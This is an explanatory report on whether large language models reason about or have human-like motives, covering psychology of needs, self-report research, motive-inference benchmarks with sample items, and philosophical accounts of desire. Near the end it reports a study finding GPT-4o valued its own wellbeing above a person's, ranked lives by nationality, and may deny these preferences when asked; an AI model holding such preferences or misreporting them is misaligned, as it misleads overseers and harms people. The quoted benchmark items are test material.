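# Motivational reasoning in large language models: what it would mean for a model to reason like a person about goals and needs

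## Motives, needs and goals, and how psychologists measure them

Motivation is what moves a person or an animal to start an action, keep at it, or stop. Psychologists have long studied it in people and laboratory animals. Recently, researchers have begun to ask whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have anything like it, or can at least reason about it as people do.

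An example shows how those questions differ. A woman gets up at six and goes for a run. A neighbour who sees her guesses that she is training for a race or worrying about her heart, and so infers another person's motive. When a colleague later asks the woman why she runs, she reports a motive of her own. She had already acted on a motive when she got out of bed to run. People do all three so routinely that they can look like a single ability, but the neighbour may guess correctly without ever running, and the runner's explanation may be sincere but wrong. A language model, too, could be good at inferring motives and have none to report or act on.

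Psychologists do not always use the terms motive, need and goal consistently. A motive is what moves an agent to start, continue or stop an action. A need is something an agent must have to survive or do well, such as food, safety or belonging. A goal is the state of affairs that an action is meant to bring about. A runner's goal may be to finish ten kilometres in under an hour. Her motive may be the wish to impress her running club, and the underlying need may be to belong. Her motivation is intrinsic if she runs because she enjoys running, and extrinsic if she runs to get something else, such as a prize or her doctor's approval. Many people run for both kinds of reason at once.

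Motivational reasoning is reasoning about motives. It can go from behaviour to motive (she runs, so perhaps she is training), from motive to behaviour (she wants to win, so she will run again tomorrow), or from a situation to both. Motivated reasoning, by contrast, is reasoning biased by what the reasoner wants to be true. If the runner reads that running damages the knees and looks for flaws in the study because she would hate to give it up, her reasoning is motivated. Her sister uses motivational reasoning when she works out why the runner is looking for flaws. Researchers have looked for both kinds of reasoning in language models, but evidence about one doesn't show whether a model does the other.

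### Theories of what people need

To test whether a model understands motives, test designers need a list of the motives people have. They have mostly borrowed these lists from psychology, as in MotiveBench, a benchmark of everyday scenarios.

The most famous list of needs comes from the American psychologist Abraham Maslow (1943), whose *A Theory of Human Motivation* sorts them into five sets: physiological needs such as food; safety; love and belonging; esteem, from oneself and from others; and self-actualization, the need to do what one is fitted for. The sets form a hierarchy. When a person lacks everything, the most basic need dominates, so a starving man thinks about, dreams about and remembers food. Once he eats regularly, the need for safety takes over, then the need for love, and so on up the hierarchy. A test designer can therefore use the theory to predict what a character will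 want next from what the character has and lacks.

Maslow drew the theory mainly from clinical experience and offered it as a framework for future research. He wrote that the order is "not nearly as rigid" as his presentation implied, and he listed seven kinds of exception. For example, some people put self-esteem before love, and some create whether or not their other needs are met. Long unemployment can permanently lower a person's aspirations until he wants only enough food, and martyrs give up everything for an ideal. A need can also emerge before the one below it is fully satisfied. Maslow illustrated this with figures he said he had made up, in which an average citizen has satisfied 85 percent of his physiological needs, 70 percent of his safety needs, 50 percent of his love needs, 40 percent of his esteem needs and 10 percent of his need for self-actualization. Later research has given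 the ordering little support. Illinois State University, in a page on Maslow's work, calls the theory highly influential but its empirical support "very limited".

Two of Maslow's less quoted remarks matter more for this report than his ranking of needs. He held that a typical act has several motives. People eat to fill the stomach and also for comfort, and in principle an observer could find all five sets of needs in a single act. A test that accepts only one motive for a character's behaviour therefore simplifies motivation. Maslow also limited his claim to what people want. A person deprived of two things will want the more basic one, but there is "no necessary implication here that he will act upon his desires".

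Clayton Alderfer, an American psychologist who studied people at work, reduced Maslow's list in 1969 to three groups: existence (material and bodily needs), relatedness (ties to other people) and growth (developing one's abilities). In Maslow's account, people move up the list as their needs are met. Alderfer added that several needs can be active at once, and that a person who makes no headway with one may fall back on a more basic one. For example, an employee with no prospect of more interesting work may start to care more about lunch with colleagues.

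Steven Reiss, another American psychologist, proposed a theory without levels. He asked large numbers of people to rate statements about what they wanted and looked for those whose ratings rose and fell together. From these he derived 16 basic desires: acceptance, curiosity, eating, family, honour, idealism, independence, order, physical activity, power, romance, saving, social contact, status, tranquility and vengeance. In his theory, everyone has all 16, but people differ in how strongly they feel each one. This makes the theory more useful than Maslow's for explaining why two people in the same situation behave differently. It also leaves more room for dispute about any single case, since the runner's outing could express physical activity, status or tranquility.

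Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s on, names three psychological needs: autonomy (acting from one's own choice), competence and relatedness. It focuses more on the quality of motivation than on the amount. Some motives fall between pure enjoyment and pure outside pressure, as when someone runs to avoid feeling guilty, or dislikes running but does it because they value being healthy. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016), a review of research on why people fail to do what they intend, reports that intentions based on a person's own beliefs about an action predict behaviour better than intentions based on social pressure.

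### How psychologists measure motivation

Psychologists can't observe motives directly, so they infer them from what they can observe. The easiest method is to give people a questionnaire, which may include direct questions ("How motivated are you?") or questions about interest, enjoyment and perceived value. The answers are self-reports, so their accuracy depends on how well people know themselves and how candid they are.

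Choices are a second source of evidence. An experimenter can offer a person two tasks and see which one they take. A stated preference is what someone says they would choose when they won't have to act on the choice, while a revealed preference is what they choose when they must carry it out. The two can differ. For example, many people who say they would choose a six o'clock run may not choose it if they then have to go.

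Persistence is how long someone keeps doing something, particularly when nobody is making them. Deci used it to study intrinsic motivation in his early experiments. He paid some students to solve puzzles, then stopped paying them and timed how long they kept playing with the puzzles in a free period. They tended to play for less of that time than students who had never been paid. Deci took this to mean that the money had reduced their interest.

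Psychologists also measure motivation by effort, or how hard someone will work for a reward. An outcome that doesn't change how hard people work has not motivated them, even if it sounds attractive. *The motivational unconscious* (Kihlstrom, 2019), a review of research on motives that people are unaware of, describes an experiment in which participants squeezed a handgrip and earned money according to the force they applied. Before each squeeze, the experimenters showed the coin at stake, a penny or a pound, but masked the image so that participants did not consciously see it. Participants still squeezed harder for the pound. The coin worked as an incentive, an outcome promised for good work, even though participants could not say anything about it.

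Performance is a poorer measure of motivation than effort because it also depends on ability. A slow runner may be trying as hard as she can. This complicates research on people and, even more, research on models, where a bad answer can mean either that the model could not do better or that it did not use its full ability. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) applied most of these measures to five models, using self-ratings, choices, effort and performance.

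### Where people's reports and acts part

In people, these measures often disagree, and how much they disagree depends heavily on the kind of report. This makes it harder to say what a human-like model should look like, because we can't simply expect its reports to match its behaviour.

The oldest evidence comes from the psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues, who measured motives by having people write stories about pictures. Trained coders then counted signs of a motive in the stories, such as characters striving to do something well. *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* (Smith, 1992) describes a 1955 study that found no correlation between the need for achievement in people's stories and the desire for achievement they reported in themselves. The two measures were also associated with different behaviour. In 1989 McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger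 generalised from this, arguing that people have implicit motives, which work outside awareness and show in their stories, and self-attributed motives, which are part of how they see themselves. According to Kihlstrom, the average correlation between the two in the 1989 paper was 0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Later data have barely changed that number. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, pooled 49 papers with 6,151 participants and found an overall correlation of 0.13. The correlation was 0.139 for achievement, 0.116 for affiliation (the wish for close, friendly relationships), and 0.038 for power, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A correlation of 0.13 means one measure accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the other.

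This does not necessarily prove that people are ignorant of their motives. Writing a story is very different from ticking boxes, and Kihlstrom regards that difference as perhaps the greatest obstacle to McClelland's conclusion. When one team rewrote the questionnaire so that its items matched the coding categories for the stories, the correlation for achievement rose from 0.00 to only 0.17, so mismatched content explains little. But different implicit measures of the same motive also correlate poorly with each other, so it is hard to be sure what any of them measures. An average correlation near zero can also hide people who know themselves fairly well. Thrash and Elliot (2002) found a correlation of 0.40 among people high in self-determination and −0.07 among people low in it.

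Nisbett and Wilson (1977) criticised self-report more broadly in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices, and that when asked why they did something, they look for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and report that. In their best-known demonstration, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

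Another of their experiments had 81 students memorize word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later name, among other things, a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of the target answers (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

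Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments on motivation. In one, researchers asked people to repeat a learning task with painful electric shocks, giving some a good reason and others a flimsy one. Those given the flimsy reason learned faster and had weaker skin responses to the shocks, as though the shocks now hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. Two published studies reported the correlation between participants' accounts of their motivational state and their behaviour, and both found none. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the researchers who ran the other studies. Three still had the data, which also showed correlations close to zero.

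Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which weakens their demonstrations. They added that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking case, argues that the shoppers' failure to identify a cause of their decision does not show that they were unaware of making it.

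More recent experiments suggest that people have considerably more insight into their own choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality or plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations in those studies only to 0.75 and 0.82.

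These results conflict with Nisbett and Wilson less than they seem to. The 1977 paper predicted that people would report accurately when the real influences are salient and plausible, and a list of nine labelled attributes makes the influences very salient. By contrast, people don't usually think of shelf position as a reason to like a stocking. Nisbett and Wilson's account has more trouble explaining why choosers did better than outside observers. Morris and colleagues showed other participants all of a person's choices and paid them to work out the weights, but these observers were less accurate than the choosers. If the choosers had only been applying common sense to their own behaviour, the observers should have matched them.

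Even an accurate report of a motive does not show whether the person will act on it. Sheeran and Webb cite a pooled analysis of 422 studies in which people's intentions correlated at 0.53 with their later behaviour. That is high for psychology, but a correlation does not show how much behaviour changes when intentions change. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Most of the gap comes from people who intend to act and then do not. Some of them forget. In one experiment, 8 percent of healthy young adults failed to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24 percent failed when their attention was divided.

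Exercise is one of the best-studied cases, and the runner is somewhat unusual here. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and doing it. Another meta-analysis, cited in *Physical activity behavior pathway from intention to action in older adults*, put the gap between intention and action at 47.6 percent.

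How well people's reports agree with their behaviour depends on what they are reporting, so there is no single human level for a model to match. The correlation is near zero for the motives in people's stories, about 0.5 for deliberate intentions, and 0.8 for the weights behind a simple choice between rented homes. A model whose reports always matched its behaviour would be more reliable than a person, and in that respect less like one. If a model's reports and behaviour diverged, a correlation alone could not show whether it was failing as people do or had no motive to report.

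### Language models, and four views of their motivation

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. That writing is full of people explaining their own and other people's behavior, in novels, court judgments, advice columns and internet forums. The model can therefore describe hunger and tiredness fluently, but nothing in its training makes it hungry or tired, so the lowest of Maslow's levels has no obvious counterpart in it.

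After this training, a model can continue a text in almost any voice. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example conversations, judgements of which answers are better, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. The character in which the model then speaks and acts is its persona. By default this is a helpful assistant, though a user can ask for a pirate or a bored teenager and usually get one. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. Whether it accurately records why the model answered as it did is an empirical question, as it was for the shoppers' explanations of why they chose their stockings.

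Researchers disagree about what human-like motivation in a large language model would be, and there are four main views. The first is that a model reasons about motivation as a person does if it can work out what people want and what they will do about it. The second, which Nahum and colleagues set out to test, is that a model has motives if its self-reports, choices and effort fit together as a person's do. The third is that any motives belong to the persona, the character the model plays, and not to the network that produces it. The fourth and most demanding view is that a preference counts as a motive only if it sometimes changes how hard the model works.

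## First view: it means working out what people want

On the first view, a model only has to be good at inferring motives. It doesn't have to want anything itself, just as someone can work out why a neighbour runs without being a runner.

The case for this view starts from what people use models for, and *HumanLLM* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists companions, personal assistants, game characters and large simulations of society. Someone who tells a companion app that their wedding is off may want advice about the deposit or comfort, and the app is of little use if it can't tell which. A researcher who asks a thousand simulated shoppers about a price rise needs each one to react as a real shopper with the same income and habits would. Both uses work if the model's guesses about people are right. Giving the model needs of its own would add nothing and might do harm, since a companion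 that craved company would have a reason to keep a lonely user at home.

Lei and colleagues borrow a formula from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, *B = f(P, E)*, in which behaviour (*B*) depends on the person (*P*) and the environment (*E*). A model that has learned *f* can predict what a person will do in a given situation, but the formula has no term for what the model wants.

Another advantage of this view is that researchers can test it. They can ask people why a character acted, ask a model the same question, and compare the answers. They have no such basis for comparison when they study a model's own motives, and even in people the standard measures of motive barely agree with each other.

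Nisbett and Wilson's work gives this view some further support. If people explain even their own behaviour much as an outsider would, a model that infers motives as well as people do can do most of what they do when they reason about motives. It would not do all of it, because the choosers in Morris and colleagues' experiments knew their own reasons better than observers did.

### Early tests of motive inference

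Researchers were testing programs on motives well before ChatGPT. In *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories* (2018), Hannah Rashkin and colleagues created labels for the motives and emotions of story characters at each step of the plot. They divided motives into five broad categories from Maslow and 19 finer ones from Reiss. Food and rest, for example, are separate motives within the category of physiological needs. They included the broad categories partly because annotators could find the full list of abstract motives overwhelming.

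A year later Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SocialIQA*, published 38,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. One question is why Jordan, who wants to tell Tracy a secret, leans towards her. The correct answer is "to make sure no one else can hear". Crowdworkers wrote many of the wrong answers as right answers to a different but related question, so that their style would not give them away. The language models of the time scored more than 20 percentage points below people. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) tested large language models on 1,954 of the questions, which covered characters' needs, intentions, reactions and next actions, and concluded that GPT-3 lacked social intelligence. Scores have since risen, and Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, report 82.9 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 82.7 percent for GPT-5.

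A question like Jordan's leaves a model little to work out, because the secret is given in the story and the answer would be the same whoever Jordan was. Outside such tests, what a person does next often depends on who they are.

### How MotiveBench works

Yong, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *MotiveBench*, wrote longer questions about more fully drawn people. They split any piece of behaviour into four parts, which they call a quadruple: the scenario, the person's profile, the motivation and the behaviour. Each scenario comes with three questions that hide different parts:

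- A motivational reasoning question gives the scenario, profile and behaviour, and asks for the motive.
- A behavioural reasoning question gives the scenario, profile and motive, and asks for the behaviour.
- A combined question gives only the scenario and profile, and asks for both.

One set of three questions is about Emily Carter, an astrophysicist. In the first, she gives up sleep to prepare a keynote speech and seems unusually tense, and the model has to say why. The right answer is that she fears falling short of the audience's standards, and one wrong answer is that she enjoys the challenge. In the second, a university overseas offers her a post, but her disabled brother relies on her and she wants to balance career and family. She proposes a modified working arrangement. In the third, she returns from a sabbatical to a backlog of work, a grant deadline and a brother who is now chronically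 ill. She delegates tasks to her team so that she can meet her duties to both work and family.

The benchmark has 200 scenarios and 600 questions. Half the scenarios started from Persona-Hub, a large collection of one-line character descriptions. A quarter came from Amazon reviews and a quarter from personal blogs, because people who write these often give their real reasons for doing things. Yong and colleagues used language models to select texts that revealed a need as well as an opinion of a product. For example, a reviewer who bought a phone to keep in touch with family showed a social need, and one who wanted a long battery life for travelling showed a safety need. The scenarios average between 87 and 225 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the source, compared with about 20 in SocialIQA.

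Models also drafted the questions. One model wrote a set, three others criticised its logic, answers and difficulty, and the first model revised it, for up to five rounds. Strong models then answered the drafts so that the researchers could choose a balance of easy, medium and hard questions. Finally, the researchers corrected every question by hand, which took about six minutes per question and about 60 hours in total. They found logical and factual errors, and some questions on which people had no clear consensus. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, two of the models that drafted questions, later took the test, which may have given them a slight advantage.

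To check the answers, the team recruited 15 people through a crowdsourcing platform. Five of them judged each question, and each divided six points among the options according to how correct they seemed. No one saw more than one question from the same scenario, so that one question could not give away the answer to another. At least three of the five agreed on 98.17 percent of the questions, and at least four on 82.5 percent. The option with the most points matched the preset answer on 93 percent of the questions and differed on about 42. The researchers then used these judgements to correct inconsistent questions.

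Yong and colleagues conclude that people's backgrounds had little or no influence on their answers. Their annotators came from fields as different as law and metallurgy, but all were students or graduates, and their average age was 23.7. We therefore can't conclude from this study that retired people, or people who left school at 16, would choose the same options.

Models tend to favour options in certain positions, so each model answered every question six times. The options were reordered each time, with the correct answer appearing once in each of the six positions, and the score is the average over the six attempts.

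### A worked example

Samantha, a country singer, shows what a hard question looks like. She has deep roots in her community and is working with barbecue cooks across Texas, which means visiting well-known restaurants, joining in the cooking and listening to local stories. The question mentions her commitment to authenticity and to connecting with her audience. It then asks what she will most likely do next, and why. The options are:

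- make a promotional video about barbecue, to improve her public image
- write a cookbook, out of a passion for cooking
- compose an emotional ballad about her barbecue experiences, to deepen her connection with the community
- organise a community concert to raise funds, out of commitment to local causes
- appear on a cooking show with a famous chef, in pursuit of fame
- plan a barbecue festival, to promote community engagement

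The right answer is the ballad. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, chose the fundraising concert, and its stated reason was that someone with strong community ties would put local causes first. Yong and colleagues object that nothing in the scenario suggests the musician wants to raise money. After just spending weeks among cooks and their stories, she would most naturally write a song about them.

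To answer correctly, a model has to notice that the text mentions community ties but not fundraising, and it has to give Samantha's profession more weight than her good character. GPT-4o was close, though the strict scoring gives no credit for that. Both options have her acting for the sake of her community, and GPT-4o was wrong mainly about what a singer would do for it.

### What the models scored

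Yong and colleagues tested 29 models, all from 2024 or earlier. When the models answered directly, GPT-4o scored highest at 80.89 percent, ahead of Qwen2.5 72B at 78.61 and Llama 3.1 70B at 76.25. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50.58. Most models did worse when told to reason step by step first.

A model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers all three questions correctly, so GPT-4o's 80.89 percent understates how often it answered individual questions correctly. Random guessing would score less than half a percent. When the questions are scored separately, as in the paper's appendix, GPT-4o gets between 88.8 and 98.8 percent, depending on the source and the type of question. Its average over all 600 questions is about 93 percent. It did best at inferring motives from behaviour (94.5 percent) and worst at predicting behaviour from motives (91.7 percent), with the combined questions in between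 (92.9 percent).

If GPT-4o's mistakes on the three questions were unrelated, multiplying its three success rates would give the share of scenarios it got fully right. The product is about 80.7 percent, almost exactly what it scored. So it seems to have made isolated mistakes about many characters rather than misreading a few completely.

A score of 100 percent represents the annotators' consensus, and an individual would probably score below it too. No person has a score on this scale, because no annotator saw all three questions of a scenario. Yong and colleagues nevertheless describe GPT-4o's shortfall from 100 percent as a gap between the model and human-level reasoning.

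Larger models did better on average. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) averaged 57.16 percent, those with 10 to 34 billion averaged 61.83 percent, and larger ones averaged 71.34 percent. Within the Llama 2 family, the score rose from 31.42 percent at 7 billion parameters to 59.36 percent at 70 billion. Newer training made up for much of the difference in size, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 58.25 percent, nearly matching the largest Llama 2. Increasing size helped less in the newer Qwen2.5 family, where going from 32 to 72 billion parameters added about half a percentage point.

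Yong and colleagues also sorted the scenarios by Maslow's five levels and compared ten of the stronger models:

| Need | GPT-4o (%) | Average of ten models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological | 85.83 | 78.86 |
| Safety | 83.20 | 76.96 |
| Love and belonging | 77.27 | 68.32 |
| Esteem | 80.01 | 70.08 |
| Self-actualization | 82.83 | 76.53 |

Scores were lowest for love and belonging. The researchers' explanation is that people often leave these needs implicit when they write, so a model can learn to sound caring without learning what causes the feelings. But esteem scored less than two points higher, and it was the lowest level for three of the ten models. If the 200 scenarios were spread evenly, each level would have 40, and a single scenario would be worth 2.5 points, which is more than the gap between the two levels. The evidence that models do worse on social needs than on bodily ones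 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do worse on love than on esteem.

### Too rational and too idealistic

Yong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its wrong answers and compared the explanations with the consensus to find out why it went wrong. They describe four faults. The model reasons too logically and overlooks emotion. It relies on general assumptions when the details suggest otherwise. It assumes people will follow ideals and social norms. It also picks actions that sound plausible without checking whether they would achieve what the character wants.

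Several of their cases resemble Samantha's. Yara, the mother of a baby with allergies, has just eaten at a café that handled allergens carefully. GPT-4o predicted that she would share her experience to help other parents, but the consensus was that she would thank the staff. Fiona, an editor, is sitting in a pizzeria that reminds her of family meals. GPT-4o predicted that she would write down her thoughts, apparently because editors write, but the consensus was that she would plan to come back with her family. In both cases, the character's feelings at that moment matter more than her role in life.

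This account fits the examples, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers illustrate the four faults with selected cases and don't count how often each occurs. They also rely on explanations that GPT-4o gave after choosing, which may be no more accurate than the reasons the shoppers gave for preferring a stocking.

### Newer models and harder tests

Two later papers that share authors with MotiveBench report scores on it for newer models. Lei and colleagues' scores are close to those in the original paper for the models the two have in common, so they appear to count whole scenarios. They report 81.7 percent for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 71.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They then trained Qwen3-8B on profiles, situations and answers taken from real people's posts and reviews, which raised its score to 74.3 percent. Some of that material came from Amazon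 and Blogger, as half of MotiveBench did. But the score also rose by three points on the Persona-Hub scenarios, so the shared sources can't explain the whole gain.

Wu and colleagues report scores of 94.0 percent for o3, 93.0 for GPT-4o, 90.9 for GPT-5 and 86.6 for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o's score matches its rate per question, so they most likely scored each question separately, although their score for Llama 3.1 70B falls between the two scales. It is safest to compare these scores only with each other. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did slightly worse than a version of GPT-4o released a year earlier, which suggests MotiveBench no longer separates strong models well. GPT-5 appears to be the newest model with a published score.

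Models still score far below people on harder tests. Wu and colleagues wrote ToMBench-Hard, a set of 800 questions about beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states, with traps for models that rely on surface cues. On the questions about intention, people scored 90 percent and o3 scored 38 percent. GPT-5 scored 26 percent, about what it would get by guessing among four options.

Some of that gap may come from the answer key. In one sample question, Isabella loves rainforests, her mother prefers museums, and Isabella invites someone called Ethan on a trip. The story gives no information about Ethan's tastes, yet the official answer is a museum tour. DeepSeek-R1 chose the rainforest, which is at least as reasonable.

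*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model revises its view of a motive as a story unfolds. It has 1,000 picture stories and 16,092 questions. In one story, Debbie is alone at a formal dinner and reaches for a phone. At that point the best explanation is curiosity. Two pictures later, the screen shows a family photograph, and the best explanation becomes a wish to feel close to the people she misses.

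Several motives can be right at once, and an answer is correct only if it includes all of them and no others. When the options described Reiss's desires in terms of the story, people answered correctly 63.9 percent of the time and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, 30.7 percent. No model got every question right in even 1 percent of the stories. Most of the stronger models ticked too many motives, so the strict rule accounts for part of the gap. But Gemini 3 Flash also scored lower than people on a measure that gives partial credit, 46.0 to 72.9.

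Models struggled with different needs here than in MotiveBench. They did well on eating, safety and romance, which a single picture can reveal, and badly on status, independence and self-actualization, which become clear only over a longer stretch of the story. In MotiveBench, self-actualization was among the easier levels. How hard a need is to infer seems to depend as much on how a test presents it as on the need itself.

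Two other studies suggest that models infer motives less well outside tidy written scenarios. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (2026) had models predict what players would do in repeated games. People drew on a player's motives when making their predictions. The models did not improve over the rounds, and they did not apply what they had seen of a player to a new game.

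*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* examined whether models take a speaker's interests into account, as a buyer does with a sales pitch. In controlled experiments, the models discounted biased sources much as people do. With real sponsored adverts, their judgements followed the rational pattern far less closely.

A model's ability to predict what one particular person would do also matters for companions and simulated people. Lei and colleagues gave models a user's profile and a situation, and asked them to pick which of eight answers came from that user's own writing. Language models, including GPT-4o, wrote the other seven. GPT-4o picked the real person's answer 5.83 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. It may have favored answers written in a model's style, so the result doesn't prove that it misunderstood the users.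 A simulation of those users would still go wrong in the same way.

### People act without being asked

Yong and colleagues ask whether models can "truly understand and exhibit" human-like motivations, but MotiveBench tests only whether models understand them. Although the model is told to immerse itself in the character, it then just picks a letter from A to F, and the choice has no consequences.

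They concede a related limit. People take one action after another, build up a life story, and act spontaneously, without anyone asking what they will do. Samantha, for example, would have to think of writing a song before she could prefer it to a cookbook. They suggest placing models in a simulated world as characters with set personalities, and judging their grasp of motives from what the characters go on to do. Chung and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their picture stories, where the model only watches. They would like future tests to cover how a character's motives would change if someone intervened.

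## Second view: a model has motives if its reports, choices and effort fit together

On the second view, a model's own reports, choices and effort must fit together as a person's do for it to have motives, and being good at guessing what motivates other people is not enough.

Psychologists talk about motivation because one motive can explain several facts about a person's behaviour. Suppose a man says he loves crosswords, picks a crossword over a magazine, stays with it for an hour and finishes it. A single motive explains all four facts, which would otherwise need separate explanations. Nahum and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. If a model's ratings of tasks predict which tasks it picks and how well it does them, and if the same influences shift all of these together, then motivation explains the model's behaviour much as it explains the man's. They call this a functional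 perspective, meaning that they judge a model only by what it does and leave open whether it feels anything. When they address whether models have motivation, they answer that models "behave as if they do".

This view can be tested without a theory of consciousness. But it is open to the objection that measures of a model's reports, choices and effort can rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to motives.

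### Desire as a disposition to act

The view has support in philosophy. In 1984, Robert Stalnaker defined wanting something as being disposed to do whatever would bring it about if your beliefs were true, a definition that leaves out how wanting feels. A runner who wants to be fit, and believes that running will make her fit, is disposed to run. If she came to believe that swimming worked better, she would be disposed to swim.

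*AI Wellbeing*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, applies this account and several others to language agents. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that stores its observations, goals and plans as text and feeds them back to it. The paper's main example is a simulated town called Smallville, whose residents are all language agents. One resident's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town inviting everyone, asked what activities they would like, and used the answers in its plan.

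Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of desire would say this agent wanted to hold the party. Representationalists require an inner state that stands for the goal and helps cause the behaviour, and a sentence in the agent's memory does both. Interpretationists require only that the behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. Functionalists in the tradition of David Lewis look for a state that has the role of desire in everyday explanations of behaviour. The main exception is the hedonic theory, which says that wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when you seem to have it, so that a system that can't feel pleasure has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely from duty, without any pleasure, and still want to do the right thing.

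They chose agents over bare language models because an agent's stored goals keep its behaviour regular, whereas they describe a bare model's dispositions as "often fleeting". Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at models and chatbots directly and find the evidence inconclusive. As evidence in favour, they note that coding agents break a large goal into smaller ones, test their work and try again when a plan fails. Against that, the user sets the goal, each session starts without memory of the last, and the behaviour that post-training instils changes with the wording of the prompt.

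A reliable disposition to do something may also not be enough to count as wanting it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees turned off. He reliably does it, but he doesn't seem to get anything he wants by doing it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a real attraction, unlike a compulsion, comes from reasoning about how to reach one's goals. A model that reliably picks one option over another could be like the crossword lover or like Quinn's radio man, and its choices alone may not show which.

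### How to fit a utility to choices

Even so, a model whose choices were inconsistent would not have the dispositions that Stalnaker describes. The largest test of whether models' choices are consistent is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes included "You receive a kayak", a rise in American interest rates, and an asteroid striking the Earth.

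From the answers they calculated a fitted utility for each outcome, a number chosen so that the numbers together predict the choices. They used a model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the value of an outcome as varying a little each time someone considers it, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean is the outcome's utility, and the standard deviation is how much that value wobbles. The probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

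P(1 over 2) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where Φ converts a number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50 percent, 0.5 into 69 percent and 1.5 into 93 percent.

In an invented example, a kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a horse has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference between the means is 0.5, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose the kayak over the horse 69 percent of the time. If ten dollars has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the model should choose the kayak over the money 93 percent of the time and the horse over the money 81 percent of the time.

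Researchers work backwards from the observed percentages, using a computer to find the means and standard deviations that best reproduce them. They then test those numbers on pairs left out of the fitting. If a model preferred the kayak to the horse, the horse to the money and the money to the kayak, no set of numbers could predict all three choices, so a good fit means that the choices are consistent with a single ranking.

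Asking about every pair takes many queries. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which used the same method on 144 scenarios, needed 102,960 queries to cover every pair ten times. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues therefore started with a random selection of pairs, then added those whose utilities looked close or whose outcomes had come up least often.

### What the fitted utilities showed

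The researchers tested 23 models and found that larger ones were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a circle like the one with the kayak, the horse and the money. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting better for larger models. GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options or put the question after a long stretch of programming.

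Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that the model may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly. This poses a difficulty for the second view, which requires reports and choices to agree.

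Mazeika and colleagues' argument that models can express indifference is less secure than their others. When a model had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often picked the same letter regardless of which outcome that letter labelled. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference because the utilities fit better when they average over both orders and count such cases as ties. But averaging would improve the fit just as much if the models had a meaningless bias towards one letter.

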